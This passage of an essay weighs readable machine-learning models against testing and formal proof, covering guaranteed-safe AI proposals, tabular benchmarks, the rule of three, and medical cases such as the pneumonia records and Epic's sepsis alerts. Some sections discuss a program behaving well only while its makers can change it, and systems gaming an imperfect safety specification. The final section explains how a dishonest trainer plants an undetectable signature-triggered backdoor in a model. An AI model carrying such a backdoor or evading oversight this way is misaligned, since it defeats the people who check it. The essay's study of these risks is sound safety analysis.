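Dalrymple and colleagues' small checker would help here. If a verifier writes out every step of its proof, people can run the checker on the proof and need not trust the verifier. Katz and colleagues proposed adding such output to Reluplex, or repeating its final calculations in exact arithmetic. These checks deal well with mistakes in the search for a proof, but the proof still applies to an idealised network rather than the one that runs, unless it also covers rounding.

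### From safe outputs to safe outcomes

The collision properties concern advice, but passengers care about whether aircraft collide. That also depends on how the aircraft turn, what the other one does and whether the sensors are accurate. To prove something about outcomes, a verifier needs a description of these things too. Dalrymple and colleagues, whose co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose that developers of safety-critical AI provide three components:

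- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not

They call a system with all three "guaranteed safe". The world model need not describe the whole world. Suppose an AI system translates a program into another programming language. The specification could require the new program to do the same as the old one and to be free of certain security flaws. The world model would only have to cover which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do.

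This approach allows the AI system itself to remain unreadable. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that it may be much easier to write a readable world model than a readable program that acts well in that world. For example, the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess well. A verifier given the rules can prove that a program never makes an illegal move, although proving that it plays well would be much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a readable program may be easier to produce in some fields.

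A verifier can also check each proposed action instead of the whole program, which avoids the doubling of cases inside the network. The AI system would have to supply a proof with every action, and nobody would carry out an action whose proof failed. Similarly, anyone can check FunSearch's 512-point cap set without reading the program that found it.

Proofs of this kind would also address the worry that a program might behave well only while its makers can change it. In the grid example, no test during training would reveal where the program goes afterwards. But an attempt to prove that it visits corner A in every round would fail, because the proof would also have to cover later rounds.

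### Is proof the only way?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the stronger claim that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee that people can safely control artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks. No system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible, and people can check its proofs on cheap, reliable hardware. They think that if no proof of safety exists, a hostile AGI will very probably find and exploit a weakness.

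They would build the checks into machines. Computer chips would run a program only if it came with a proof that it met the required specification, and DNA synthesisers would make a molecule only if it came with a proof that it was safe. Someone who wanted to use AI to design and release a virus would then face such a check at every stage, from designing the virus to flying the drones that spread it.

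Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect most of the programs that pass these checks to be neural networks, which they consider too messy inside to prove things about easily. They would use networks to discover a method, then have AI write it as ordinary code together with a proof. Michaud and colleagues did this for binary addition, but proving larger programs correct has taken enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which people proved correct largely by hand. They expect AI to make such work fast, and report that a system from Meta proved 82.6 per cent of the theorems in one mathematical library in 2022.

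Tegmark and Omohundro's main claim is almost true by definition, since only a proof can provide the certainty of a proof. It does not show that anyone can obtain a proof for a very capable system, or that less certain safeguards would be too weak. A system may also be safe even though nobody has proved it. Eight months later, they co-wrote a more cautious paper with Dalrymple and others, in which the group calls for a range of safety methods and says that its approach "may not be the only route" to strong guarantees.

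### Writing a specification for "do no harm"

A proof is only as useful as its specification, and most neural networks don't have a specification. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) point out in *Prophecy* that engineers usually design safety-critical software from written requirements, whereas networks learn from examples. Their tool, also called Prophecy, tries to recover rules from a trained network. It records which units are active for each of many inputs, trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from that activity, and uses a verifier to try to prove the resulting rules.

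One of Prophecy's rules identified pictures of the digit 2. It was right for all 917 training pictures that it matched, but for only about 95 per cent of the new pictures it matched, so trying to prove a rule is useful even when the rule fits all the training data. When a proof fails, Prophecy narrows the range of inputs, down to a single known example if necessary. The rules help people understand and monitor a network, but they describe what the network already does, so proving them cannot show that the network does what people want.

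For a chatbot, people would have to write the specification themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but checking that would require a reliable way to read its beliefs, which nobody has for an unreadable model.

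A specification that only approximates "harm" might work in ordinary cases and fail when a powerful system optimizes for it. If developers retrain a program until it meets the specification, they select for programs that meet it in any way, including ways nobody intended. The proof would be valid but establish the wrong property. People could also use a trained neural network to define "harm" in the specification, but they would then have to trust a second unreadable program to check the first.

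Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many useful specifications are much easier to write, such as that a computer lets nobody log in without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser never makes certain known pathogens. A specification for a whole system can also be simpler than one for its parts. Engineers can define what it means for a car to hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can say precisely which arrangements of pixels show one. AI systems could also suggest specifications and find cases in which two proposals differ.

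They add that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal goal too, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. This is true, but mistakes in that goal matter more when people rely on a proof alone. A developer who trains a chatbot on an imperfect objective can still notice bad answers in tests and correct them, while someone who treats a proof as sufficient has no second check. The examples are good reasons to prove narrow properties of locks, chips and laboratory machines, but they do not show how to specify everything a general-purpose assistant should avoid.

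### When the world differs from the model

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone can build a provably safe AGI for the real world. He warns that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

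Small errors in a world model can add up. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in a model that has at most a probability ε (epsilon) of being wrong at each step. The probability that it meets the specification in the real world is then at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 1 in 1,000, the proof guarantees at least a 90 per cent chance of safety over 100 steps, but only 37 per cent over 1,000. The real chance over 1,000 steps may be higher, but the proof doesn't provide much assurance of that. Developers could have each proof cover a shorter period and require a new one before the system continues.

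Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and outsiders can challenge them. They think accurate world models must be possible if AI systems can carry out plans complicated enough to endanger humanity. This second argument is weaker, because the proof needs a model that people can check, and the knowledge that lets an AI system plan may be as unreadable as the rest of the system.

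People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that was both readable and highly accurate. They suggest that the world model should instead allow a range of possible behaviours, and that the verifier should prove the system safe for all of them. The range is hard to choose. If the model allows other drivers to do anything, the verifier cannot prove that any self-driving car is safe on the road, but if it assumes that they obey the law, the proof does not cover a driver who runs a red light.

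They would therefore monitor the world while the system runs. If events did not match the model, a simpler and more trustworthy backup would take over and bring the system to a safe state. This suits a car, which can slow down and pull over. It would help less with a newly designed molecule if the error in the model was discovered only after people had taken the molecule.

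## Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin's main proposal would bar a black box from high-stakes work only where a readable model performs as well. How many unreadable programs the rule would remove depends on how often that happens, which varies with the kind of data. On tables, readable models are about as accurate as the methods that led the field until recently, but less accurate than the newest neural networks. On photographs, the models that people call readable are only partly readable. Nobody has a readable program that handles language nearly as well as a large language model.

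### The FICO contest

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, ran a contest with Google and several universities. It supplied records of people who had applied to borrow against their homes, and entrants had to predict who would fail to repay on time. The organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it. Rudin's team found that a readable model predicted about as well as the black boxes they tried, so they submitted the readable model instead. A team from IBM won first prize, also with readable rules.

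This is good evidence about one dataset, but loan repayment is hard to predict because it is noisy, and Semenova and colleagues would expect simple models to do well on such outcomes. Black-box models have also improved since 2018.

### A sum of curves

Many comparisons now use the explainable boosting machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research, as the readable competitor. It modifies boosted trees, an unreadable method that dominated prediction from tabular data for years. Boosting fits a small decision tree to the data, fits a second tree to the first one's errors, and continues for hundreds or thousands of trees. The prediction is the sum of their outputs. One tree may test age, then income, then debt, so nobody can tell what age contributes to the prediction without following every tree.

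In an EBM, each tree may use only one column. All the trees about age then add up to a single curve, which a person can look at, and the finished program has the form

score = constant + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + a few pair terms such as f12(x1, x2)

To make a prediction by hand, a person reads one value off each curve, looks up the pair terms in small tables, and adds up all the values. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) explain in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* that training processes the columns in turn and chooses the pairs automatically.

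Exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, shows why the pairs matter. Suppose the program has only a constant and one curve for each input, and outputs 1 when the score is above zero. The scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0), because both sums contain the constant twice and each curve's value at 0 and at 1. But the first sum must be at most zero and the second must be above zero, so no such curves exist. A pair table with four cells solves the problem. If the right answer depended on whether an odd number of three inputs were on, pair tables would fail too, and the program would need a table for all three inputs. EBMs can include such tables, but the standard software does not draw them.

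Liyanage and Thayasivam quote results for three well-known datasets from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that implements EBMs. The published scores measure how often a model ranks a pair of people correctly, for example by placing someone who earns over $50,000 above someone who does not. The table converts these scores into the share of pairs that each model ranks in the wrong order. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, is readable too, while random forests and XGBoost (a popular version of boosted trees) are not.

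| Dataset | Logistic regression | EBM | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 9.3% | 7.2% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Heart Disease | 10.5% | 10.2% | 11.0% | 14.9% |
| Credit card fraud | 2.1% | 1.9% | 5.0% | 1.9% |

On these data, choosing the EBM loses no accuracy. However, three datasets from a package's own documentation are a weak test, and small differences between methods are unstable. When Liyanage and Thayasivam ran the EBM on Heart Disease themselves, it put 11.3 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, which would place it slightly behind logistic regression and the random forest.

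### What a TabArena rating hides

A broader test should use many datasets that nobody chose to favour one method. For *TabArena* (2025), Erickson, Purucker and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They discarded duplicates, artificial problems, datasets with quality faults, and tables with fewer than 500 training rows or more than 250,000. They started with 16 kinds of model, including EBMs and linear models, and tested most of them with 200 random settings as well as the default.

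TabArena rates methods with Elo, the system used to rate chess players. It compares two methods on each dataset, and the one with the smaller error wins. A method rated 400 points above another should win about 10 times out of 11, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. In *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from Prior Labs, the company that makes TabPFN, the new network scored 1,677. LightGBM, another version of boosted trees, scored 1,438 after tuning. The 239-point gap implies that TabPFN-3 should win on about 80 per cent of datasets, which agrees with the win rate that Prior Labs reports.

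The rating does not measure the size of the wins. If one method had an error of 10.0 per cent on every dataset and another had 10.1 per cent, the first would win every time and their ratings would be very far apart, though few users would care about the difference. TabArena therefore also reports improvability, the percentage by which a method's error would fall if the user switched to the best method for that dataset. The average was 6.9 per cent for TabPFN-3 and 13.6 per cent for tuned LightGBM. A fall of 13.6 per cent would take a LightGBM model's error from 10 per cent to about 8.6 per cent.

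Neither figure is relevant to Rudin's rule, because people cannot read a network or a thousand trees. Prior Labs' tables compare TabPFN-3 with boosted trees and other networks but omit EBMs and linear models.

The best black box also keeps changing. By the end of October, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reported in *TabAbax* that TabPFN-3 scored 1,626 on a leaderboard of 99 methods, below their own network, which ranked 11th. In November, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) placed two other networks, LimiX-2-1016 and Kumo-Tabular, at the top. A regulator who required a readable model to match the best black box would have to specify a date for the comparison.

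### Readable models against the newer networks

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) makes the comparison that Rudin's rule requires. It tests readable and unreadable methods on four collections of classification problems, one of them drawn from TabArena. TabICLv2 is a network similar in kind to TabPFN, and CatBoost is a version of boosted trees. The table shows average error rates, calculated from the paper's average accuracies.

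| Collection | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69 datasets) | 23.6% | 16.0% | 15.1% | 12.8% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 19.4% | 13.5% | 13.4% | 12.0% |
| TALENT (181) | 26.2% | 22.1% | 20.1% | 17.0% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 22.0% | 17.5% | 17.6% | 16.1% |

The EBM is about as accurate as CatBoost on two collections and one or two points worse on the others. Rudin's claim about tables would be roughly right if boosted trees were still the best unreadable option, but the EBM is 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points worse than TabICLv2. On TabArena-Lite, the EBM gets 135 of every 1,000 cases wrong and TabICLv2 gets 120 wrong. Logistic regression is much less accurate than the EBM, so the accuracy people lose by choosing a readable model depends heavily on which one they use.

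Readable models lose more accuracy when the task is to predict a quantity, such as a price. Eisenberg and colleagues compared models on 119 such problems. They measured error on a scale where a perfect model scores 0 and always predicting the average scores about 1. TabICLv2 scored 0.479, CatBoost 0.537, the EBM 0.601 and a linear model 0.702. The EBM's typical error was about a quarter larger than TabICLv2's.

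The real loss of accuracy from using a readable model could be smaller than these tables suggest. No model received more than 1,600 training rows, and Erickson and colleagues found that networks of this kind do best on small datasets. On tables with 100,000 to a million rows, Prior Labs could not show a statistically significant lead in rank for TabPFN-3 over XGBoost and CatBoost after eight hours of tuning. Eisenberg and colleagues were also promoting their own method, and Rudin has complained that researchers often tune rival methods poorly. Many of the problems in such collections are also unlike those in courts and hospitals. TabArena's tables include the prices of diamonds and the strength of concrete. Chance probably affects these less than it affects whether a person commits a crime, so a complicated model has more patterns to find.

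However, an EBM for a table with 40 columns has 40 curves plus its pair tables, far more than a judge could take in during a hearing. The comparison also includes no short rule lists or point scores, such as those CORELS and RiskSLIM produce. These are more restricted than an EBM, so they will probably lose more accuracy on many datasets, although a three-rule list matched COMPAS in accuracy.

An average is also a poor guide to any single decision. A gap of 1.5 points could mean that the EBM is slightly less accurate on every dataset, or that it ties on most and is much less accurate on a few. Rudin's rule would apply to one use at a time, so a hospital would have to compare models on its own records.

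### A readable last step

Eisenberg and colleagues tried to match the network's accuracy with a more readable model. Their method first fits one linear model to the whole dataset, using the network's predictions as targets. For each new case, it uses TabICLv2's internal activity to find the 400 most similar training cases, then fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those cases. The prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs. A bank could therefore tell an applicant exactly how much weight her debt and income carried in her score.

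The method was wrong in 12.3 per cent of cases on TabArena-Lite, compared with 12.0 per cent for TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons across the four collections. However, an unreadable network chose the 400 cases and supplied the targets. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a column with a weight of zero can still affect the prediction by influencing which cases count as similar. For example, an applicant could receive a different decision at another address even if postcode had a weight of zero.

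Much of the accuracy comes from the correction based on similar cases. On ten datasets, the shared linear model alone was right 76.1 per cent of the time, and adding the correction raised this to 89.9 per cent. Only part of this program is readable by the definition used so far, because a person can check the final addition but cannot say why the network treated one set of cases as similar and another as different.

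Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the networks themselves. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, they looked for simple rules that reproduce how the networks reach their answers. For TabICLv2, the rule is to average the network's final activity over the training cases in each class, then choose the class whose average is nearest to the new case. Across 49 datasets, this rule was right 85.4 per cent of the time, compared with 86.4 per cent for the whole network. For TabPFNv2, an earlier version of TabPFN, the rule is a vote in which some training cases count much more than others.

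The rule for TabICLv2 met the study's tests of agreement on 43 of 49 datasets, and the rule for TabPFNv2 met them on 40. The rules also predicted failures. If TabPFNv2 acts as though it takes a weighted vote, false labels on the cases with the most weight should mislead it, and they did. But Biloš and colleagues describe the rules as summaries of the networks' behaviour and do not claim that they reproduce the internal computation. The rules also start from activity that the network has already calculated, which is the part people cannot read. No simple rule reproduced TabICLv2's predictions when it predicted a quantity instead of a class.

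### Matching parts of photographs

A single pixel has no meaning on its own, unlike a column in a table, so any accurate program for photographs must first turn pixels into more useful features. So far, only trained networks do this well. The prototype networks that Rudin recommends use an ordinary network for this first stage and restrict the computation that follows.

The ordinary network divides a photograph into a grid and describes each square with a list of numbers. The prototype network stores similar lists, called prototypes, for each species of bird. After training, each prototype is identical to the list for one part of a training photograph, so a person can look at that part. To classify a new photograph, the program finds the square most similar to each prototype, multiplies the similarities by weights, and adds them up for each species. Suppose all the weights are 1, and the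 new bird's head and throat match the clay-coloured sparrow's prototypes with similarities of 3.1 and 2.4, for a total of 5.5. If the best matches for another sparrow are 1.2 and 2.0, its total is 3.2, and the program chooses the clay-coloured sparrow.

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), which Rudin co-wrote, tested this design on 200 species. The prototype version was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network it was built from, and the gap varied by network. Adding together the scores of several prototype networks can recover accuracy, but it gives a person more comparisons to read.

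Flint's objection, that the early layers remain opaque, has practical consequences. The program may compute very different lists of numbers for two patches that look alike to a person, or similar lists for two that look different. Hoffmann and colleagues showed this in *This Looks Like That… Does It?* (2021) by altering photographs so slightly that people would not notice. The program then matched a prototype of one part of a bird with an unrelated part of the picture. Even ordinary JPEG compression could change the similarities.

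A radiologist who used such a program could see that it had matched a shadow on an X-ray with a tumour in an earlier one. She could reject an obviously silly match, but she could not tell whether the similarity came from the shape of the shadow or from a compression artefact in both files. The 3.5 points are therefore the accuracy lost by making only the last step readable, and nobody knows how much a fully readable program for photographs would lose.

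### Language models with most of their weights at zero

Researchers at OpenAI have measured how much ability a language model loses when they make it easier to read (Gao et al., 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). They trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, so it has less room to mix unrelated concepts and a person has fewer connections to trace.

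The researchers set the models simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while the model still did the task well, replacing each removed unit's activity with its average. The remaining units formed the circuit for that task. In the quotation-mark circuit, one unit detects quotation marks and another records whether a mark is single or double. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type.

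The circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. People could also use the sparse models' circuits to predict mistakes. One circuit measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long enough text would dilute the average and make the model get the depth wrong, and tests confirmed this. Flint and Soares ask for this kind of prediction about an untested case.

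Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Larger sparse models could be both more capable and easier to read than smaller ones, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has at least 28,000 times that many weights. A readable circuit for quotation marks also covers only one small task and leaves the rest of the model unexplained.

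Rudin's first rule would permit large language models for general tasks, since no readable model performs at the same level. The rule could still matter for narrower text tasks. A company that uses a language model to sort insurance claims into five categories could compare it with a readable model that looks for particular words, and the readable model might do well enough.

### Does reading a model improve the data?

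All these comparisons hold the data fixed, so they can't test Rudin's claim that reading a model helps people correct the data and so raises accuracy. TabArena is especially unsuitable because its curators had already discarded datasets with quality faults or other serious problems.

Rudin's main evidence is the New York electrical grid project described earlier, which had no comparison group. Reading the models could have helped there, because an odd curve, like the lower risk for asthma patients in the pneumonia data, can prompt someone to ask how the records came about. But another team might have found the same errors by plotting each column or talking to the engineers who kept the records.

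In Liyanage and Thayasivam's EBM for Adult Income, sex was the fourth most important column. They added a penalty to the objective for any difference between the shares of men and women the model predicted to earn over $50,000. Sex fell to tenth place, and errors on 8,141 people rose only from 1,024 to 1,040. The ranking shows that the model gave sex less weight, but the data also record whether someone is a husband or a wife, so a model can largely infer sex from another column. Finding out whether the predictions became more equal would still require counting them for men and women.

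Even if reading a model helps people improve the data, that doesn't mean they should deploy the readable model. An analyst could use an EBM to find and correct the errors, then train TabPFN on the corrected table. TabPFN would benefit from the corrections too, and might remain more accurate. Rudin's argument about data is therefore a strong reason to build a readable model during development, but a weaker reason to use it for the final decisions. Once deployed, the readable model would have a further advantage only if new errors kept appearing and people noticed them by reading individual predictions.

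### Three kinds of team

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Organisers would give many teams the same raw hospital records, with all the original errors left in, and the same number of weeks to work on them. They would assign each team at random to one of three methods:

- build a readable model, use it to correct the data, and submit a readable model
- build an unreadable model with the usual checks and after-the-fact explanations, and submit that
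- build a readable model to correct the data, then train and submit an unreadable one

The organisers would then freeze all the programs and score them on patients from the following year, including some at a hospital that had supplied no records. If the first group did as well as the third, and both did better than the second, Rudin would be right that programs can be readable without losing accuracy. If the third group did best, reading would have helped, but hospitals would still lose some accuracy by deploying the readable model. If the second group did as well as the third, reading would not have improved on ordinary checks.

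Such a test needs relatively few patients because every program can make predictions for the same people. If exactly one of two programs is right in 5 per cent of cases, about 4,000 patients would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference between the programs' error rates. Finding enough teams would be harder. Each method would need perhaps ten, because with only one team per method, a single gifted analyst could decide the result. FICO's contest shows that researchers will enter such a competition. The organisers of a new one would have to give teams the uncleaned data and wait a year before naming a winner.

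## Whether testing can replace understanding

Testing a program on next year's patients would show how often it goes wrong on similar patients. London would let a hospital rely on such tests if they were careful enough, while Flint would still want to know how the program works. How much a good test record proves depends on how rare a failure people need to rule out and how closely the tests resemble the program's later use.

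### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the cases it meets, and testers draw n of those cases at random. It passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The testers want the highest failure rate that would still give them a clean record one time in 20:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such sets of tests would finish without a failure.

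| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time at one test per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 13 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

When Shah defended the sorting network, he imagined that it had passed several million tests. Three million clean tests would put its failure rate below one in a million. If people used it a billion times a day, it could still return up to 1,000 wrong lists a day.

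The count applies only to the program that was tested. If a network fails a test and its developers retrain it, every weight may change, so the result is a new program and they have to start the count again from zero.

### A billion hours without a failure

Designers of life-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, often aim for about one failure in a billion hours. Under the rule of three, showing by testing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 34 years.

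Butler and Finelli, at NASA, made this argument about ordinary hand-written software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their stricter target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy of a system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and they say testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

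They also considered two shortcuts. One is to repair each bug as it turns up and project the trend. In an experiment they cite, one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If that pace continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would by itself take hundreds of thousands of years. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions and let them vote. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, two would fail together about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Networks trained on the same records would probably share even more mistakes.

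Later writers on software safety have mostly agreed. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but says that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

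Testing can't show that an unreadable network is reliable enough to be in sole charge of an aircraft, but a readable program wouldn't necessarily be safe there either. Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment can show that any design method produces systems that reliable, since the experiment would take just as long as testing the system directly. An engineer who has read every line of a flight controller has good reasons to trust it, but she has no measurement showing that programs checked this way fail fatally less than once in a billion hours.

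Testing can be practical for programs that act rarely and that people can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to their target takes about 1.3 years if a system takes one input a day and each test lasts a tenth of a second. Someone must also be able to judge each output that fast, which is easy for a sorted list and usually impossible for a diagnosis. Flint's sorting network could process three billion lists in 50 minutes at a million a second, so the number of tests is not much of an obstacle. But Flint worried about lists longer than any in the tests, and the rule of three does not apply to those.

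### Cases that no test included

The rule assumes that testers draw their cases from the same source as the cases in use. Suppose instead that a share q of the cases in use belongs to a kind that no test included, and that the program may fail on all of them. The most that n clean tests can then show, with the same confidence, is:

failure rate in use ≤ (1 − q) × 3/n + q

Suppose a program makes no errors in three million tests on scans from a hospital's old type of scanner. If all the hospital's scans came from that type, the upper limit on the program's error rate would be about one in a million. But if 1 per cent come from a new type, the limit is about 1 per cent, and more tests on the old scanners won't lower it. The hospital has to find out which kinds of scans its tests don't cover, and people have often been wrong about that.

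### Asthma in the pneumonia records

In the mid-1990s, researchers on an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, the network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The score is again the share of pairs ranked in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5.

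The team had also run a program that learned readable rules from the records. It was less accurate than the network, but one of its rules linked asthma to a lower risk of death, the pattern that London discusses. Doctors traced this pattern to the intensive care that patients with asthma usually received.

A test on held-back records could not expose this fault, because the held-back patients had received intensive care too. Suppose 5 per cent of asthma patients die with that care and 20 per cent would die at home. A network that predicts 5 per cent will look accurate in the test. If a hospital then sends 100 of these patients home because the network predicts a low risk, 15 more will die than with intensive care.

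The researchers withheld the network and used logistic regression. They assumed, but did not demonstrate, that the network had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct that fault, but rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. It might, for example, recommend sending pregnant women home because they too had received extra care. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

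Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model from the same family as the explainable boosting machine on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. It scored 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says it was as accurate as the best of the old networks on those records. The model's curves immediately showed the asthma pattern, as well as a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease, probably for the same reason.

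The rule learner had missed those two patterns. A hospital that read its rules and corrected only the one about asthma would have left two similar faults in any network that had learned them, so reading one program is an unreliable way to find out what another has learned.

Testers could also have found the asthma pattern without reading the network, by changing only the asthma entry in a patient's record, as Babic and colleagues suggest, and comparing the two predictions. Each record has 46 entries, so checking each one would have been quick, and a computer could also check all 1,035 pairs. Someone who knew medicine would still have had to look at the results and object to the pattern. Whether the pattern is a fault also depends on the use, as London says. Caruana notes that an insurer setting money aside for future care would be right to count asthma patients as lower risks, since they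 will keep receiving intensive care.

### X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34 per cent of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where about 1 per cent did. A network trained on both sets scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

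Much of the higher score reflected which hospital patients came from rather than the condition of their lungs. A rule that ignored the image and rated every Mount Sinai patient as riskier than every NIH patient scored 0.861. Within each institution, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network scored 0.805 and 0.733.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from the two institutions. Heat maps showed that it relied heavily on metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, though most other parts of the image could also be used to identify the hospital. These findings concern only the hospital network. Nobody showed directly what the pneumonia network used, although people often say that it relied on the tokens.

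The better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each institution.

| Pneumonia in training data | Score at the same two institutions | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital an X-ray came from helped predict pneumonia, the network did better on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on those from elsewhere, although the Indiana scores are rough because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. Local testing would not necessarily have helped, since a network could also tell every time whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from the emergency department or the wards. The researchers learned only afterwards, by looking through the images themselves, that the two used scanners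 from different manufacturers.

Developers now expect such problems and look for them before patients are affected. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system that found more cancers than the first human reader on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The researchers then ran it on new mammograms at 12 sites without letting it influence anyone's care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the score at which the system flags a mammogram as suspicious.

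### Epic's sepsis alerts

In 2018 Epic, an American company that sells software for patient records, released a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test in 2021, in which the program scored only 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect (Sánchez, *Augmentation or erosion?*, 2026). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that scores across several such tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

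Epic's program was a form of logistic regression, though the case is often cited in arguments against black boxes. Anyone could have followed its calculation if Epic had published the weights. One suspected cause of its poor results is that it counted antibiotics as a warning sign, although a doctor who prescribes them may already suspect an infection. An outsider with the formula might have objected to that immediately.

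Epic replaced the program in 2022 with boosted trees, which are much harder to read. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version scored higher in all four. The comparison is not quite fair to the old version, because each health system had adjusted the new one to its own past records.

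The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. Even with the right threshold, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, despite its poor results.

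### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better-chosen tests could have exposed the fault in these cases. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that tests cannot always expose a fault if the person who trains the program is dishonest.

Their construction uses a digital signature, which lets a computer confirm who sent a message. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can forge one in a realistic amount of time. A dishonest trainer first trains an ordinary program, say for approving loans, and then adds a check that treats the least important digits of an application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the check reverses the ordinary program's answer; otherwise the answer stands. The trainer can then turn any refusal into an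 approval by changing a few digits that no one would notice.

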